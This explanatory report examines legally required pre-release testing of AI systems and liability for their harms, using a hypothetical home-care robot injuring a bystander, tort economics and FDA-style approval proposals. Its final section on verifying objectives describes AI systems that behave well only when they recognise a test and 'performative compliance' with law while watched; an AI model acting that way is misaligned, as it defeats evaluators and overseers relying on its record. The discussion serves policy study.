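# Required testing of AI systems before release, and liability for the harm they cause

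## What does it mean to make testing a legal condition of operating an AI system?

A testing requirement allows a company to sell or operate a product only after somebody has tested it. Governments have long imposed such requirements on medicines, aircraft and cars, and some laws and many proposals now apply them to artificial intelligence. Testers may question a chatbot, or they may run a system in a simulated environment, where it can act without affecting the real world. For example, they may drive a car's software through a virtual city or leave an AI agent to work for hours on a closed computer network. The testers want to know what the system aims at, what good it does and what harm it may cause.

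Liability law determines who must pay when a product hurts someone, whether or not the product was tested first. A testing law changes what courts later treat as careful behaviour, and the threat of lawsuits changes how seriously companies take their tests.

### Degrees of legal force

A law can deal with testing at length and still not require anybody to pass a test. In rising order of force, it can:

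1. Leave testing voluntary. California's SB 813 creates a class of government-credentialed auditors, but no AI company has to hire one, as Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out.
2. Require the developer (the firm that builds an AI model or system and supplies it) to publish results. Under California's SB 53, the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, must publish a report before deploying it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to the law firm ZwillGen.
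3. Require the developer to declare that the product conforms to a standard. The maker of an electric kettle for the European market checks it against EU safety rules, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark itself.
4. Require a certificate from an outside body. A company that wants to sell a pacemaker in the EU needs one from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to check such products.
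5. Forbid release without government approval. To sell the same pacemaker in the United States, the company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes as "in effect, a private license".

The biggest step is from publishing results to declaring conformity, because that introduces a pass mark. The kettle maker runs its own test, but it may not sell a kettle that fails. SB 53 has no such requirement, and Moses writes that nothing in California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

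Voluntary testing can also be more rigorous than testing required by law. Outside experts invited by a developer may well find more than an official who reads the developer's paperwork. Some schemes also fit the list badly. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposes a statute that would push developers towards certification through heavier liability rather than a ban.

### A home-care robot, from test to injury

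In a hypothetical case, a model company trains a general-purpose AI model that can interpret camera images, follow spoken instructions and plan a sequence of actions. A robot maker licenses the model, trains it further on household tasks and installs it in a wheeled, one-armed robot that fetches medicine, warms food and steadies people as they stand up. Both firms are developers, one of the model and the other of the finished robot.

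The robot maker hires a testing laboratory, the tester, to run the robot's software through 20,000 simulated days in virtual flats where residents drop things, change their minds and fall over. The software passes, and the laboratory sends its report to the regulator, the public authority that can allow or forbid release. The regulator allows the release. A care agency then buys 300 robots and places them with its clients. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. One client, an 84-year-old man, is the user.

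Four months later he asks the robot to hurry up with his tea. A neighbour has let herself in and is kneeling in the hall to unlace her boots. The robot comes round the corner, does not recognise a kneeling adult as a person, and runs into her. She has burns, a broken wrist and losses of $200,000. She is a bystander who did not buy anything, sign anything or agree to have a robot near her.

Investigators find three things that may have contributed to the accident. None of the virtual flats contained a kneeling visitor. Six weeks before the accident, the model company had released an update that improved planning but slightly worsened the recognition of people in unusual postures. The care agency had also raised the robots' top speed above the maker's recommendation because clients complained about the wait.

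### What the neighbour would have to prove

Most accident claims turn on negligence. Under that rule, as the Harvard economist Shavell (2008) defines it in *Liability for Accidents*, an injurer pays only if he took less care than a standard set by the court, known as due care. The neighbour would have to show that somebody skipped a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken. The agency's decision to exceed the recommended speed is an obvious candidate. Statutes and industry practice also matter. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A firm that skipped a required test would therefore be in a weak position at trial.

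Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm he causes however careful he was. Courts apply this rule mainly to a few especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. They generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* criticises this condition because it exempts every common activity, no matter how much harm it does. Under that condition, strict liability might cover home robots while they were rare and stop covering them as they spread. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they add that courts are reluctant to extend the list, and usually decline to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control, which happened here when the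 agency bought the robot.

The neighbour could also bring a product liability claim. People often call this liability strict, and she would not always need to prove carelessness, but she would usually have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a bad weld in this robot's arm, while a design defect is present in every unit. A software fault is normally in every copy, so it would normally be a design defect. In 1998, influential guidance for US judges moved to a test for design defects that weighs a product's risk against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* describes that test as closer to negligence than to strict liability. Software also may not count as a "product" at all. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the few US cases by 2024 most often found that it did not, unless it came inside a physical product. That would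 favour a claim against the robot maker over one against the model company.

Whichever liability rule applies, the injured neighbour must also prove causation. In Shavell's example, a polluting firm pays only for the cancers its pollution caused. If the robot would have hit the neighbour just as hard at the recommended speed, the agency's change of setting did not cause her injury, however careless it was. Causation would be harder to prove for the model company's update, because she would have to show that a change in training changed the model's behaviour and that this change in behaviour caused the collision.

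Finally, suppose the robot maker and the agency are both liable. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full $200,000 from either, and the firm that pays can try to recover a share from the other. Without that rule, she would get $100,000 if the court split responsibility equally and the agency had gone bankrupt.

### Why the law uses both rules in advance and lawsuits afterwards

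In ideal conditions, the threat of lawsuits would be enough to make firms take the right amount of care. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Shavell shows that under strict liability the firm chooses this x without being told to, because it bears both costs. Under negligence, the court has to work out this x and set it as due care, and the firm then chooses it to avoid liability.

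Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of an activity they lead a firm to take on. Under negligence, a robot maker that has taken due care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it will tend to put more robots into homes than it would under strict liability, where it would pay for all the accidents.

Nobody would need a testing law under those conditions, but real conditions differ. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) identifies four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

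When a company understands a risk better than the state does, it usually makes sense to let the company choose its own precautions and hold it liable for its mistakes. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel (2023) thinks this holds for AI, since developers know their own code and what each precaution would cost, and the technology moves faster than regulators can. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) agree that the companies hold much of the expertise, and describe the government as facing an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave the public exposed.

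A model company may know more than the regulator and still have little idea how its model will behave in a stranger's home. A required test can produce information that neither had. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) use this idea in a separate argument for setting rules in advance, in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Courts make errors, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and discourages firms from useful activity, so society may benefit from gathering information about risk beforehand and basing safety standards on it.

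The ability to pay matters because a firm with $50 million in assets can lose no more than $50 million, whether it causes an accident that costs $60 million or $600 million. Economists call an injurer who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". Large firms can be judgment-proof as well as individuals, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, and empirical studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the problem. Damages for a broken wrist will not bankrupt a robot maker, but damages for a catastrophe that kills thousands might exceed the worth of any developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the threat of damages cannot give a company enough reason to prevent harm on that scale.

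The case for setting rules in advance is also stronger when an injurer may never be sued, typically because the harm is spread thinly over many people, slow to appear or hard to trace. For example, a job applicant screened out by a model may never learn that a model was involved. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a US government report, raises this difficulty about AI harms generally. Sarel adds that if a system keeps learning, it may no longer show the fault by the time a case reaches court.

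Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combines the last two problems in one expression. If y is the firm's assets and q is the probability that a victim sues, the firm minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If the harm is $200 million, the firm has $50 million in assets and there is an even chance of a suit, the firm will choose its precautions as though an accident cost $25 million, one eighth of the actual harm.

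Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. But those costs arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless firms alike. Sarel therefore counts cost in favour of liability, and adds that a developer facing strict national rules could move its servers abroad. The cost of required testing depends heavily on who must test, because examining the handful of companies that build frontier models should cost far less than examining every business that deploys one.

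Sarel finds that three of the four factors tend to favour liability, provided developers have the money to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues weigh much the same considerations but would choose regulation if they had to choose. They disagree largely because they have different accidents in mind. Sarel's running example is a lawyer who copies a chatbot's mistake about property law into a brief, while van der Merwe and colleagues consider a computer worm that spreads to millions of machines. The home-care robot could produce either sort of case. Liability can deal with one collision in one hall, but it would work much less well for a flaw in the underlying model that appeared in every robot on the same day.

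Regulation and liability can be used together. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all. Without liability, the best standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Liability helps because the more dangerous firms know their own risk, and the prospect of paying damages leads them to take more care than the standard requires. The regulator can then lower the standard, which saves the safer firms some money. Adding liability does not help if firms are very unlikely to pay damages, because none of them will then exceed the standard. Nor is a standard needed if every firm that causes harm is sure to be sued and can pay in full, because liability alone is then enough.

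Sarel is less confident about combining regulation and liability. A regulator that expects lawsuits to deter companies may relax its own efforts, and litigation costs raise prices and may drive out small developers. But regulation alone typically does not compensate injured people, as Kaminski (2023) observes in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, and the version common in AI law lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide.

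Shavell's model also assumes that the regulator can tell whether a firm has met the standard. An inspector can check a saw by measuring its guard, but for the home-care robot the regulator has only a record of 20,000 simulated days, which is useful to the extent that the virtual flats resemble real ones.

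## How would a law requiring tests before release be built?

A regulator can judge a record of 20,000 simulated days only against rules written beforehand. Whoever drafts those rules must settle which systems need a test, where testing takes place, what the developer files, who tests, who decides, what the certificate covers, which later changes require a new test, and what happens after release.

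Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act (2016) answers nearly all of these questions. The legislature would state the law's purpose, which is to keep AI safe, secure, under human control and in line with human interests. A new agency would write the detailed standards and certify systems that meet them, and the courts would hear claims for harm. Scherer offered the act to start a conversation, and no legislature has passed it, but it is complete enough to show how one choice affects the next.

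### Which systems need a test

Scherer's act would apply to artificial intelligence in general and let the agency define the term, because experts disagree about what it means. The legislature would have to ratify the definition, because that definition also sets the limits of the agency's power. Programs in commercial use twelve months before the law passed would normally be exempt, though the agency could set up a separate review for any that looked dangerous.

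*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes a federal agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tutt points out that most algorithms, such as those that recommend films, are harmless when they fail, so the agency would require approval only for certain complex and dangerous classes. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) would instead require a licence for any engineer who builds commercial AI products.

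A vague definition does the most damage when the law bans something outright. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces further improvements, would cover a company that uses a coding agent on its training software. A mistake about the boundary would be less serious under Scherer's act, because a system on the wrong side would face heavier liability but stay on the market.

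The drafter must also choose when the test is due. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to such laws in the United States, considers requiring approval at three points: before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and before it lets customers use the model online. Lorica discusses another option, testing before a developer uses a model internally to build its successor. Scherer's agency would certify systems intended for commercial sale, so it might never review a model that a company kept for its own research.

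*Safe before sale* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, recommends requiring approval when a risk can be identified but has not yet spread. For models whose weights will be published, approval has to come before publication because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a company that offers its model only online can still switch it off.

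### Where the testing takes place

A developer has to run its system before it can get a certificate, so Scherer would exempt testing from the strict liability that applies to uncertified systems, provided the developer follows the agency's rules for a closed environment. Those rules might forbid testing on networked computers, on robots or other machines that can move physical objects, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. The agency could change the rules immediately and hold the public consultation and ratifying vote afterwards.

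Drug regulation shows why an exemption for testing needs limits. Under the US law of 1938, doctors could give patients any quantity of an unapproved drug if they called it an experiment. Tutt recounts that the American company that sought approval for thalidomide, a sedative, distributed tens of thousands of doses this way before it applied. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects.

Scherer's limits also have drawbacks. Under the exemption, the maker of the home-care robot could test the robot's software in a virtual flat, but not its arm. An AI agent designed to work on the internet would have to be tested on an imitation of the internet. The limit on computing power looks odd today, because the largest models most need testing, and a low limit would leave their developers to test them at their own risk.

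The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators also consider supervised testing in real-world conditions. Drug companies already test in stages, usually on animals, then on fewer than 100 people, then several hundred, then as many as 3,000. A robot maker could test first in simulated flats, then in a laboratory flat with actors, and then in twenty homes with a supervisor present. The law would have to specify who pays if a trial injures somebody.

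### What the developer files

An applicant under Scherer's act would have to disclose:

- the complete source code;
- a description of every hardware and software environment in which it tested the system;
- how the system performed in each of them;
- anything else that bears on safety.

The word "every" matters because it stops a developer from reporting only the tests that went well. The first item, source code, is out of date. The source code of a modern AI model reveals little about its behaviour, most of which comes from the weights, so a drafter today would ask for access to the weights and for records of the training data.

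The FDA also controls what the company sets out to prove. For the riskiest products, it must approve the design of a clinical trial, including the results that will count as success, before the trial begins. In a hypothetical example from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the developer of software that guides blood draws agrees to a trial at 15 sites with 50 patients each, and to a target of 98% accuracy. The robot maker would likewise have to name an acceptable number of collisions before it ran the 20,000 simulated days and knew how many there were.

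The law must also specify what the test contains. In March 2026 Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment companies to install automated systems for detecting money laundering and fraud. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) report in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* that the order requires yearly audits but sets no standard for testing an AI tool before a bank buys it. They built their own test from 150 messages, 66 of them modelled on genuine alerts from Nigerian banks and payment apps, and gave it to six commercial models. Several models labelled most of those 66 suspicious or fraudulent.

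None of the four widely used safety benchmarks that Uduimoh and colleagues examined contains Nigerian bank messages, so a model could do well on all of them and still reject most genuine alerts from Nigerian banks. The new test is small, and one researcher assigned the first labels, though a specialist in Nigerian banking security reviewed them all. Even so, a buyer would want to know about this fault, and a law that required only "a safety test" would not have revealed it.

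### Who runs the tests

Under Scherer's proposal, the developer would test first and file the results, and the agency would then run tests in its own laboratory. Other schemes rely mainly on the developer, or on a private body that the government or an accreditation service has approved.

Developers know their systems best and can test them throughout development. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, thinks they also have enough reason to act on what they find. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. Anthropic found this in its own tests, held back the public release and gave a small group of companies access so they could strengthen their defences, none of which was required by law. But one company's restraint is weak evidence of what a rival would do with the same result, especially a rival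 short of money.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of certification work left largely to the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let aircraft makers' employees do much of this work on its behalf. Boeing gave the MAX software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff either did not learn of the change or did not understand what it meant. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had delegated too much. Congress tightened the rules at the end of that year.

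The FAA had delegated such work for decades, and crashes caused by a faulty design had become very rare, so the case does not prove that delegation always fails. But the people best placed to notice the problem worked for the company that would have had to pay to fix it, and the FAA had kept too little expertise of its own on this system to notice what it had not been told.

Accredited private bodies are a middle course. California's SB 813 relies on them, as does the policy writer Dean Ball's plan to give developers with private certification some protection from lawsuits. Typically, one organisation writes a standard, a certifier checks products against it, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, finds that experienced certifiers already exist for complex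 information technology, but they lack customers and a clear aim. Early AI standards described how a company should make decisions but not what those decisions should achieve. A robot maker might be certified for following an orderly procedure to choose a top speed, even if that speed was dangerous. The working group concludes that governments must set the aims, because a standards committee has no mandate to decide what society wants from AI.

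A certifier also has a commercial reason to please the developer that pays it. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that overseers find more faults, and more serious ones, when they depend less on the industry's money and expertise, though the studies it cites are about financial auditing. Drafters of the law can reduce the problem by having the regulator choose the laboratory and charge the developer a fee.

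Government laboratories have no financial stake in whether a system is sold, but they are expensive to staff. The FDA, which also regulates food and tobacco, has about 18,000 employees and a budget of $8 billion. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has a little over 1,000 employees. Few people understand both AI and certification, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute report warns, and AI companies compete to hire them.

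The FDA deals with this by dividing the work according to risk. It assesses the most dangerous devices itself and lets accredited outsiders help with medium-risk ones. A similar division would make sense for AI. Every developer would test its own systems, an accredited laboratory chosen by the regulator would check products such as the home-care robot, and government staff would concentrate on the few models that could do harm on a very large scale.

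### Who decides whether a system passes

Scherer's agency would publish the standards it applied, on matters such as the risk of physical harm, the system's goals and ways to keep it under human control. Specialist staff would decide each application. A board, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval, would write the rules. Scherer wants experts to make these decisions because a court considers one accident at a time and relies on witnesses the two sides have picked.

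Tutt prefers one agency for all dangerous algorithms. If the road regulator judged cars and the aviation regulator judged drones, the same algorithm could face two different standards, and neither regulator would learn from the other's mistakes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also call for a new expert agency, because the US government keeps stretching laws that Congress wrote for other industries. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, fears that the White House would control such an agency. Gadinis would instead rely on independent standard-setting and auditing.

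The Ada Lovelace Institute would have a regulator for general-purpose models approve the model, and existing agencies approve its riskier uses in their own fields. This fits the home-care robot well, since a regulator that understands language models may know very little about steadying an 84-year-old on his feet. But it requires a second application, and each regulator might assume that the other has checked the difficult part.

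In the United States, only Congress could set up such a system. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize rules of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that approving AI models would need a new statute. Developers might also argue that the Constitution protects a model as speech, but Mark and Scher think an approval scheme would probably survive that challenge. Without a statute, the government has to rely largely on agreements such as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of October 2026 between the White House and leading AI companies. Londono (2026) explains in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that this commitment is voluntary.

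### What the certificate covers

Scherer's agency could certify a system only for certain settings, or only with certain safety procedures. Tutt's example is a driving algorithm that an agency approves only for motorways, with penalties for using it on other roads. A certificate for the home-care robot could state a maximum speed. The care agency that raised the speed would then have been operating the robot outside its certificate, and the neighbour would have had a much simpler case.

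Saparning (2026) goes further in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposing a separate authorisation for each deployment. The application would describe the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of human supervisors, how to shut it down and its intended use. The system would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. It would pass only if every score reached the threshold for that country and field. Where lives are at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

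Suppose the threshold is 70 on every measure, and the home-care robot scores 82, 78, 90, 73 and 88. It would pass the ordinary test, but if the 73 for human control has a margin of error of 5 points either way, the true score could be as low as 68, and the robot would fail. The authority could also approve a deployment on conditions, such as a human veto or more detailed logs. The certificate would have an expiry date, and the authority could revoke it after a serious incident. A hospital or insurer could check its status electronically.

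Under Saparning's scheme, a care agency would learn what it needs to know, which is whether it may use this robot in these homes. But the scheme would require many more decisions, since one model may have thousands of business customers. Its calculations also depend on the quality of the scores. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but a rule that demands a high score makes sense only if a high score means low risk. There is also no agreed way to measure alignment on a scale of 100.

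### Changes and incidents after release

Software changes far more often than drugs. Developers would put off repairs if every update needed a full test, but without any retesting the certificate would soon apply to a version no longer in use. Scherer proposes a quicker procedure for new versions of a certified system, perhaps modelled on the one for generic drugs, and another for a system that moves to a new setting, such as from cars to aircraft. The comparison with generics is weak because a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the approved original, whereas developers release a new version of a model because it behaves differently.

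The FDA has a better tool for medical software, the predetermined change control plan. The developer describes in advance the changes it expects to make and then needs no new approval to make them, although a new use still requires approval. A plan for the home-care robot might allow any update that left the robot at least as good at recognising people in a fixed set of images. If the set had included people kneeling or crouching, the update that preceded the accident would have failed that test.

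Comparing every updated version of an AI system with the one that passed the full test would prevent small losses from adding up. The FDA clears many medical devices because they resemble one already on the market. Reviews of this route have found what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "predicate creep", in which each generation resembles the last but the latest has drifted far from the original. If a regulator of AI accepts a 2% loss in some ability at each update, ten updates can remove about 18% of it.

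Other people may also alter a certified system. Under Scherer's act, a developer could lose its protection if it sold the system to a distributor without a contract forbidding modification. In court, the judge would first decide whether the system still matched a certified version and, if not, at what point it had stopped matching. Defendants before that point would keep the lighter liability, and those after it would face strict liability. This works for goods that pass from maker to dealer to user, but it is harder to apply to the robot, because the model company sent its update after the care agency had bought the product.

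Regulators also need to hear about failures. The FDA requires companies to report harmful events, reviews safety data every six to twelve months and can order a recall. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also have AI developers and deployers report near misses and let regulators force a company to suspend a harmful model. Incident reporting does not depend on an approval system. The AEI report describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that already include it. Scherer's act is weaker on this point. It requires the agency to publish a report whenever a lawsuit over the design of a certified system succeeds, but a lawsuit can take years, and a settlement might produce no report.

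### Heavier liability or a ban

Scherer's act would let anyone sell an uncertified system, but with stricter liability for harm. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If the system had no certificate, everyone who developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable, jointly and severally. The neighbour could then recover her full losses from the model company, the robot maker or the care agency without proving that any of them was careless. This should make a care agency hesitate to buy an uncertified robot.

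Scherer chose this design because he thought an agency with the power to ban products would stifle innovation. A firm with a good product could instead sell it without certification and accept the risk of liability. But the design relies on the threat of damages, which has little effect on a firm that cannot pay them, whether or not its product is certified. Scherer accepts that a stricter system like the FDA's might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk.

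Under the FDA's system, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. In 1937, Tutt recounts, a Tennessee company dissolved a medicine in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and Congress responded the following year by introducing review before sale. When the application for thalidomide arrived in 1960, the FDA held it up for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even basic animal trials. During that year, it emerged abroad that the drug caused birth defects. The United States had only a handful of cases, while thousands of children were affected worldwide.

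A ban also leads companies to learn more about their products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. Large technology firms can treat a fine as a business expense, but they cannot treat a refusal to let them sell that way.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

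Lyons objects to comparing AI models with drugs. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are limited and researchers can measure them. A language model may receive almost any request, and even its developers cannot predict all its failures. Lyons therefore argues that a government certificate would give the public "a false sense of security".

The Ada Lovelace Institute supports approval but sees a similar difficulty. The FDA can regulate even products with many uses because experts understand how they cause harm, and the harm always begins when they are distributed to consumers. With a general-purpose model, experts often cannot say where a danger begins. If criminals use a chatbot to write software that steals passwords, the risk may have arisen when the developer trained the model to write code, when it opened the model to the public, or when another firm built a product on it. In 2023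 the institute said that methods for modelling such risks were poor or non-existent.

These are good reasons not to certify a general-purpose model as "safe", but weaker reasons not to test one, because a test can find a particular danger even when it cannot rule out all the others. In Lyons's own example, Anthropic's tests found that Mythos could exploit security flaws before the model was released to the public. A regulator with access could have run similar tests, and could have done the same at a company less inclined to hold its product back. Approval for a stated use is also easier to defend than general approval, because a robot that fetches medicine and warms food has a limited set of tasks, while nobody can list everything that a language model might do.

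*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a scheme for approving frontier models but also favours preparing for it over adopting it immediately. It lists three urgent steps and four more that governments should pursue before requiring approval for these models. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) would keep the FDA's role in medical algorithms but make it less dominant. Developers would disclose the information behind their algorithms, and hospitals and insurers would add their own evaluations from everyday use. That could work for products with expert buyers, but an old man who receives a care robot can't evaluate it.

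### What required testing costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. The second phase of a drug trial can last two years and the third up to four, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then. People also go without a good product while they wait, and this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sues over a robot released a year late. However, drug trials are slow largely because human bodies respond slowly. A laboratory can run thousands of simulated days at once, so a test in software might take weeks. Staged trials in real homes would take longer, but the thalidomide case shows that even a year's delay can be worthwhile. A regulator can limit the delay by setting itself a deadline and by giving quicker review to components that have already passed, as the FDA does.

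Required testing may also favour large firms. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Ada Lovelace Institute links this expense to weak competition and high drug prices. Lyons points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing system in 2023, and that established companies have often welcomed regulation that keeps competitors out. The burden is much heavier for firms that sell few units. A $10 million test programme adds about $33,000 to the price of each robot if the maker sells 300, and about $330 if it sells 30,000.

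The usual reply is to adjust the requirements to the risk, with lighter duties and practical help for small companies that have few users. Lighter duties are reasonable when fewer users means less potential harm, but they would be a mistake for a small company whose model could help someone build a weapon. Public funding for the test would be better in that case, because it would reduce the company's costs without weakening the requirements.

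A third worry is that the industry will come to control its regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, though the article it cites dates from 2008. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying it to help them sell opioids. AI regulators would be at least as exposed, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies they would regulate. Tutt accepts the danger but thinks the likely alternative is incoherent regulation or none. Stable funding and independent experts would help. So would keeping lawsuits available, as Scherer proposes even for certified systems, because a court could then examine a product approved by a regulator too friendly to the industry.

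Standards also go out of date. Mark and Scher think approval is sound policy, but they consider slow rulemaking by US agencies its largest obstacle. Scherer proposes putting the aims in the statute, leaving the tests to the agency and letting it amend the testing rules immediately. This would give officials considerable power, and developers might see requirements change halfway through a project. It would still be better than a fixed list of tests, which developers would learn to train their systems to pass.

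## How can a test verify objectives, benefits and risks?

Testers can measure the home-care robot's benefits by counting medicines delivered on time, and its risks by counting collisions. They have to infer its objective from what it does, because an objective is not something they can count.

### Objectives

"Objective" can mean the purpose a developer states, the measure used to reward the system in training, or the aim that best describes its behaviour in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes similar meanings, because rewarding a system for something in training does not show that the system maximises it afterwards. Suppose the robot maker says its robot exists to keep residents safe at home. In training, the software earned ten points for each finished task and lost fifty for each collision. In the virtual flats, it finishes tasks quickly and keeps clear of people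 who are standing up.

The regulator can read the stated purpose in the application, and the measure used to train the robot is in the developer's records. A test can show that the robot falls short of its purpose or that the measure was badly chosen. To check the measure, testers would look for runs that scored well but that a carer would find unacceptable, such as one in which the robot saved time by squeezing past a resident in a doorway.

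Behaviour is harder to interpret because several objectives may explain it equally well. If the medicine was in the kitchen in every virtual flat, a robot that had learned to fetch medicine would get the same score as one that had learned to fetch boxes from the kitchen. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills but pursues something other than what training rewarded. Testers can tell the two robots apart by moving the medicine to the bathroom, but they can test only for alternative objectives they have thought of.

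*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that more observation of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each works for patients with good and poor blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease fit all the existing data perfectly, but they make different predictions for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment would work for 20% of these new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first would work for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI's choice for these patients would depend on which model it had learned, and testers can't tell from its record which one it learned.

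That result assumes a competent system that always picks what it expects to work best, so the limit applies even in a favourable case. An observer can still sometimes rule out at least one choice the system might make if the new condition was common in the original data.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, more radically, that nobody can measure goals objectively, even by examining a system's internal states. On this view, attributing a goal to a system shows only how well a formal model fits it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats measuring goals as worth attempting, but warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives as systems become more capable. A system with bad objectives may behave well because that is useful to it, especially if it can recognise a test.

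This matters for proposals to certify an objective directly, such as one that would require some AI agents to show that they follow the law before anyone deploys them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while somebody is checking, and proposes adding monitoring and restrictions after release. A regulator could more reliably certify behaviour under stated conditions, for example that the robot stopped for people in every listed posture.

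### Benefits

A system's benefit depends on the baseline it is compared with. Software that guides blood draws with 98% accuracy is better than nurses who manage 95% but worse than nurses who manage 99%. For the home-care robot, the baseline could be no system, a human carer or last year's robot.

The most sensible baseline is what would happen if the regulator refused approval. If clients would otherwise be alone at night, the right comparison is with no help. If the care agency would otherwise send a person, comparing the robot with no help overstates its benefits. Comparing it with last year's robot is easiest, but this shows only that the product hasn't got worse, and a series of such comparisons can hide the gradual decline that the Ada Lovelace Institute found among medical devices.

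The comparison must also be like for like. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this goes wrong with driverless cars. US crash reports count incidents without the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will look more dangerous. One study compared crash rates over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with human benchmarks, but even that comparison depends on matching places, road types and driving conditions. A human carer may be in a flat for an hour a day and the robot for all twenty-four. Counting accidents per day would favour the carer, while counting them per hour would favour the robot if it is idle for most of the day. Counting accidents per completed task would be fairer.

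After choosing a baseline, the regulator has to decide whether the developer must show that the system is better than the baseline or only that it is "no worse". To show that it is better, the developer must rule out that it is equal to the baseline or worse. To show that it is "no worse", which medical researchers call non-inferiority, the developer need only rule out a shortfall larger than a margin agreed in advance.

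Suppose human carers deliver the right medicine on time in 1,900 of 2,000 cases (95%), and the robot does so in 1,910 of 2,000 (95.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.8 percentage points worse to 1.8 points better. This does not show that the robot is better, because the interval includes zero. If the agreed margin for counting as "no worse" was two points, the robot meets it.

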